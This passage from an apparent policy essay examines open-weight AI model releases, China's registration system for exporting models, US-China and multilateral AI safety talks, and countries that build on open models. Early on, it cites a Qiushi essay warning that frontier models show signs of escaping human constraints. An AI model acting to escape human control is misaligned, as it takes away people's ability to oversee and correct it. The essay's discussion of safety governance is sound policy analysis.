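Chinese officials also say they fear losing control of AI. The ministry cites that fear and the risk of malicious groups obtaining the technology as reasons for the controls. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

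These warnings could lead to restrictions on open weights, but they haven't yet. The commerce ministry discussed loss of control and its support for open source in the same answer. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes a post in which a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that both companies had completed registration within a week of the announcement. The registration system was already in force in November, but it did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open models yet.

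The system could become stricter without a new law. 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese business news outlet, says that MiniMax registered models it expected to release as well as ones it had already released, so the government can learn of some open releases in advance. If it began to delay or refuse approvals, it would be using the system to control exports as well as count them. This would change the race more than any American proposal to ban Chinese models, because it would stop the weights from becoming public. It could also leave China with powerful models that only its own companies and army could use, which is the outcome Amodei fears most.

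### What recent international talks leave out

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that in September they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. If criminals attacked an American hospital with a Chinese open model, China could use the channel to quickly share evidence that its government was not involved, but neither country could withdraw the model.

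Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of these commitments covers who may publish a model. Requiring human control of weapons also doesn't stop criminals from misusing models that they download and control themselves.

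Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. For an open model, testing matters more than alerts because it can happen before release. But without common limits, one signatory could publish a model that another would withhold. China, where most of the leading open models come from, did not sign, and neither did the United States or Meta.

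On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Such a framework would have to deal with an earlier commitment to openness in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, where UN member states listed "open artificial intelligence models" among the digital public goods that empower societies, provided they follow the law and do no harm. The compact does not explain how to ensure that a downloaded model does no harm.

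### Countries that rely on open models

Many governments value open weights because the alternative is renting AI from an American or Chinese company that could cut them off. The June order against Anthropic showed that this could happen overnight.

Singapore has reduced its dependence on any one supplier. Its national programme, AI Singapore, has built versions of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. If one of these companies stopped publishing weights, the programme could turn to another. In its 2025 strategy for AI adoption, the European Commission encourages public bodies to buy European products, with a focus on open-source AI.

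Switzerland went further in 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained from scratch, along with its code and information on its data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^24 operations. The MIRI draft would ban such a project, even though Apertus was well behind the frontier. A limit low enough to prevent superintelligence would also stop a small country from building its own replacement for foreign models.

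On the other hand, a halt would benefit countries that rely on open models, because their existing models would stop falling behind if nobody could train better closed ones. The draft also suggests offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join. But a government that wants independence may not want to rely on a council led by the United States and China for that access.

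Open weights provide only partial independence, because a country that downloads K3 still needs expensive chips to run it and depends on Moonshot for a successor.

### Why rivals might cooperate on open-weight safety

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus, including employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They described managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and are irreversible.

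The consensus argues that some safety research helps everyone without giving any competitor much of an advantage, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. A gang could use a Chinese open model to attack a hospital in China as easily as one in the United States, so China also benefits if Moonshot learns how to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of its models. The consensus recommends joint work on safeguards, such as data filtering and tests of altered models, and on preparing society for misuse that the safeguards fail to prevent.

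Cooperation is easier on some of these than on others. Sharing a filter for dangerous biology documents gives a rival little commercial advantage. Detailed results from hacking tests are more sensitive because they may reveal what a country's best models can do to its enemies. The consensus covers research rather than policy, so it doesn't commit anyone to withholding a dangerous model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish many of the leading open models, do not appear among its contributors.

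A narrow agreement could still build on this shared interest. The United States and China could each require developers to report a capable open model and test whether it helps users make biological weapons before publishing its weights. China already makes companies register some releases, while the American review framework is voluntary and covers only closed models. Each country could check the other's work by testing the published model, without inspecting any laboratories. If a model failed, its release could not be undone, but the other government would have evidence to raise through the incident channel before the next release. The agreement would make the release of a model that helps with biological weapons less likely, though it wouldn't slow the race, and it would require much less trust than a limit on training.
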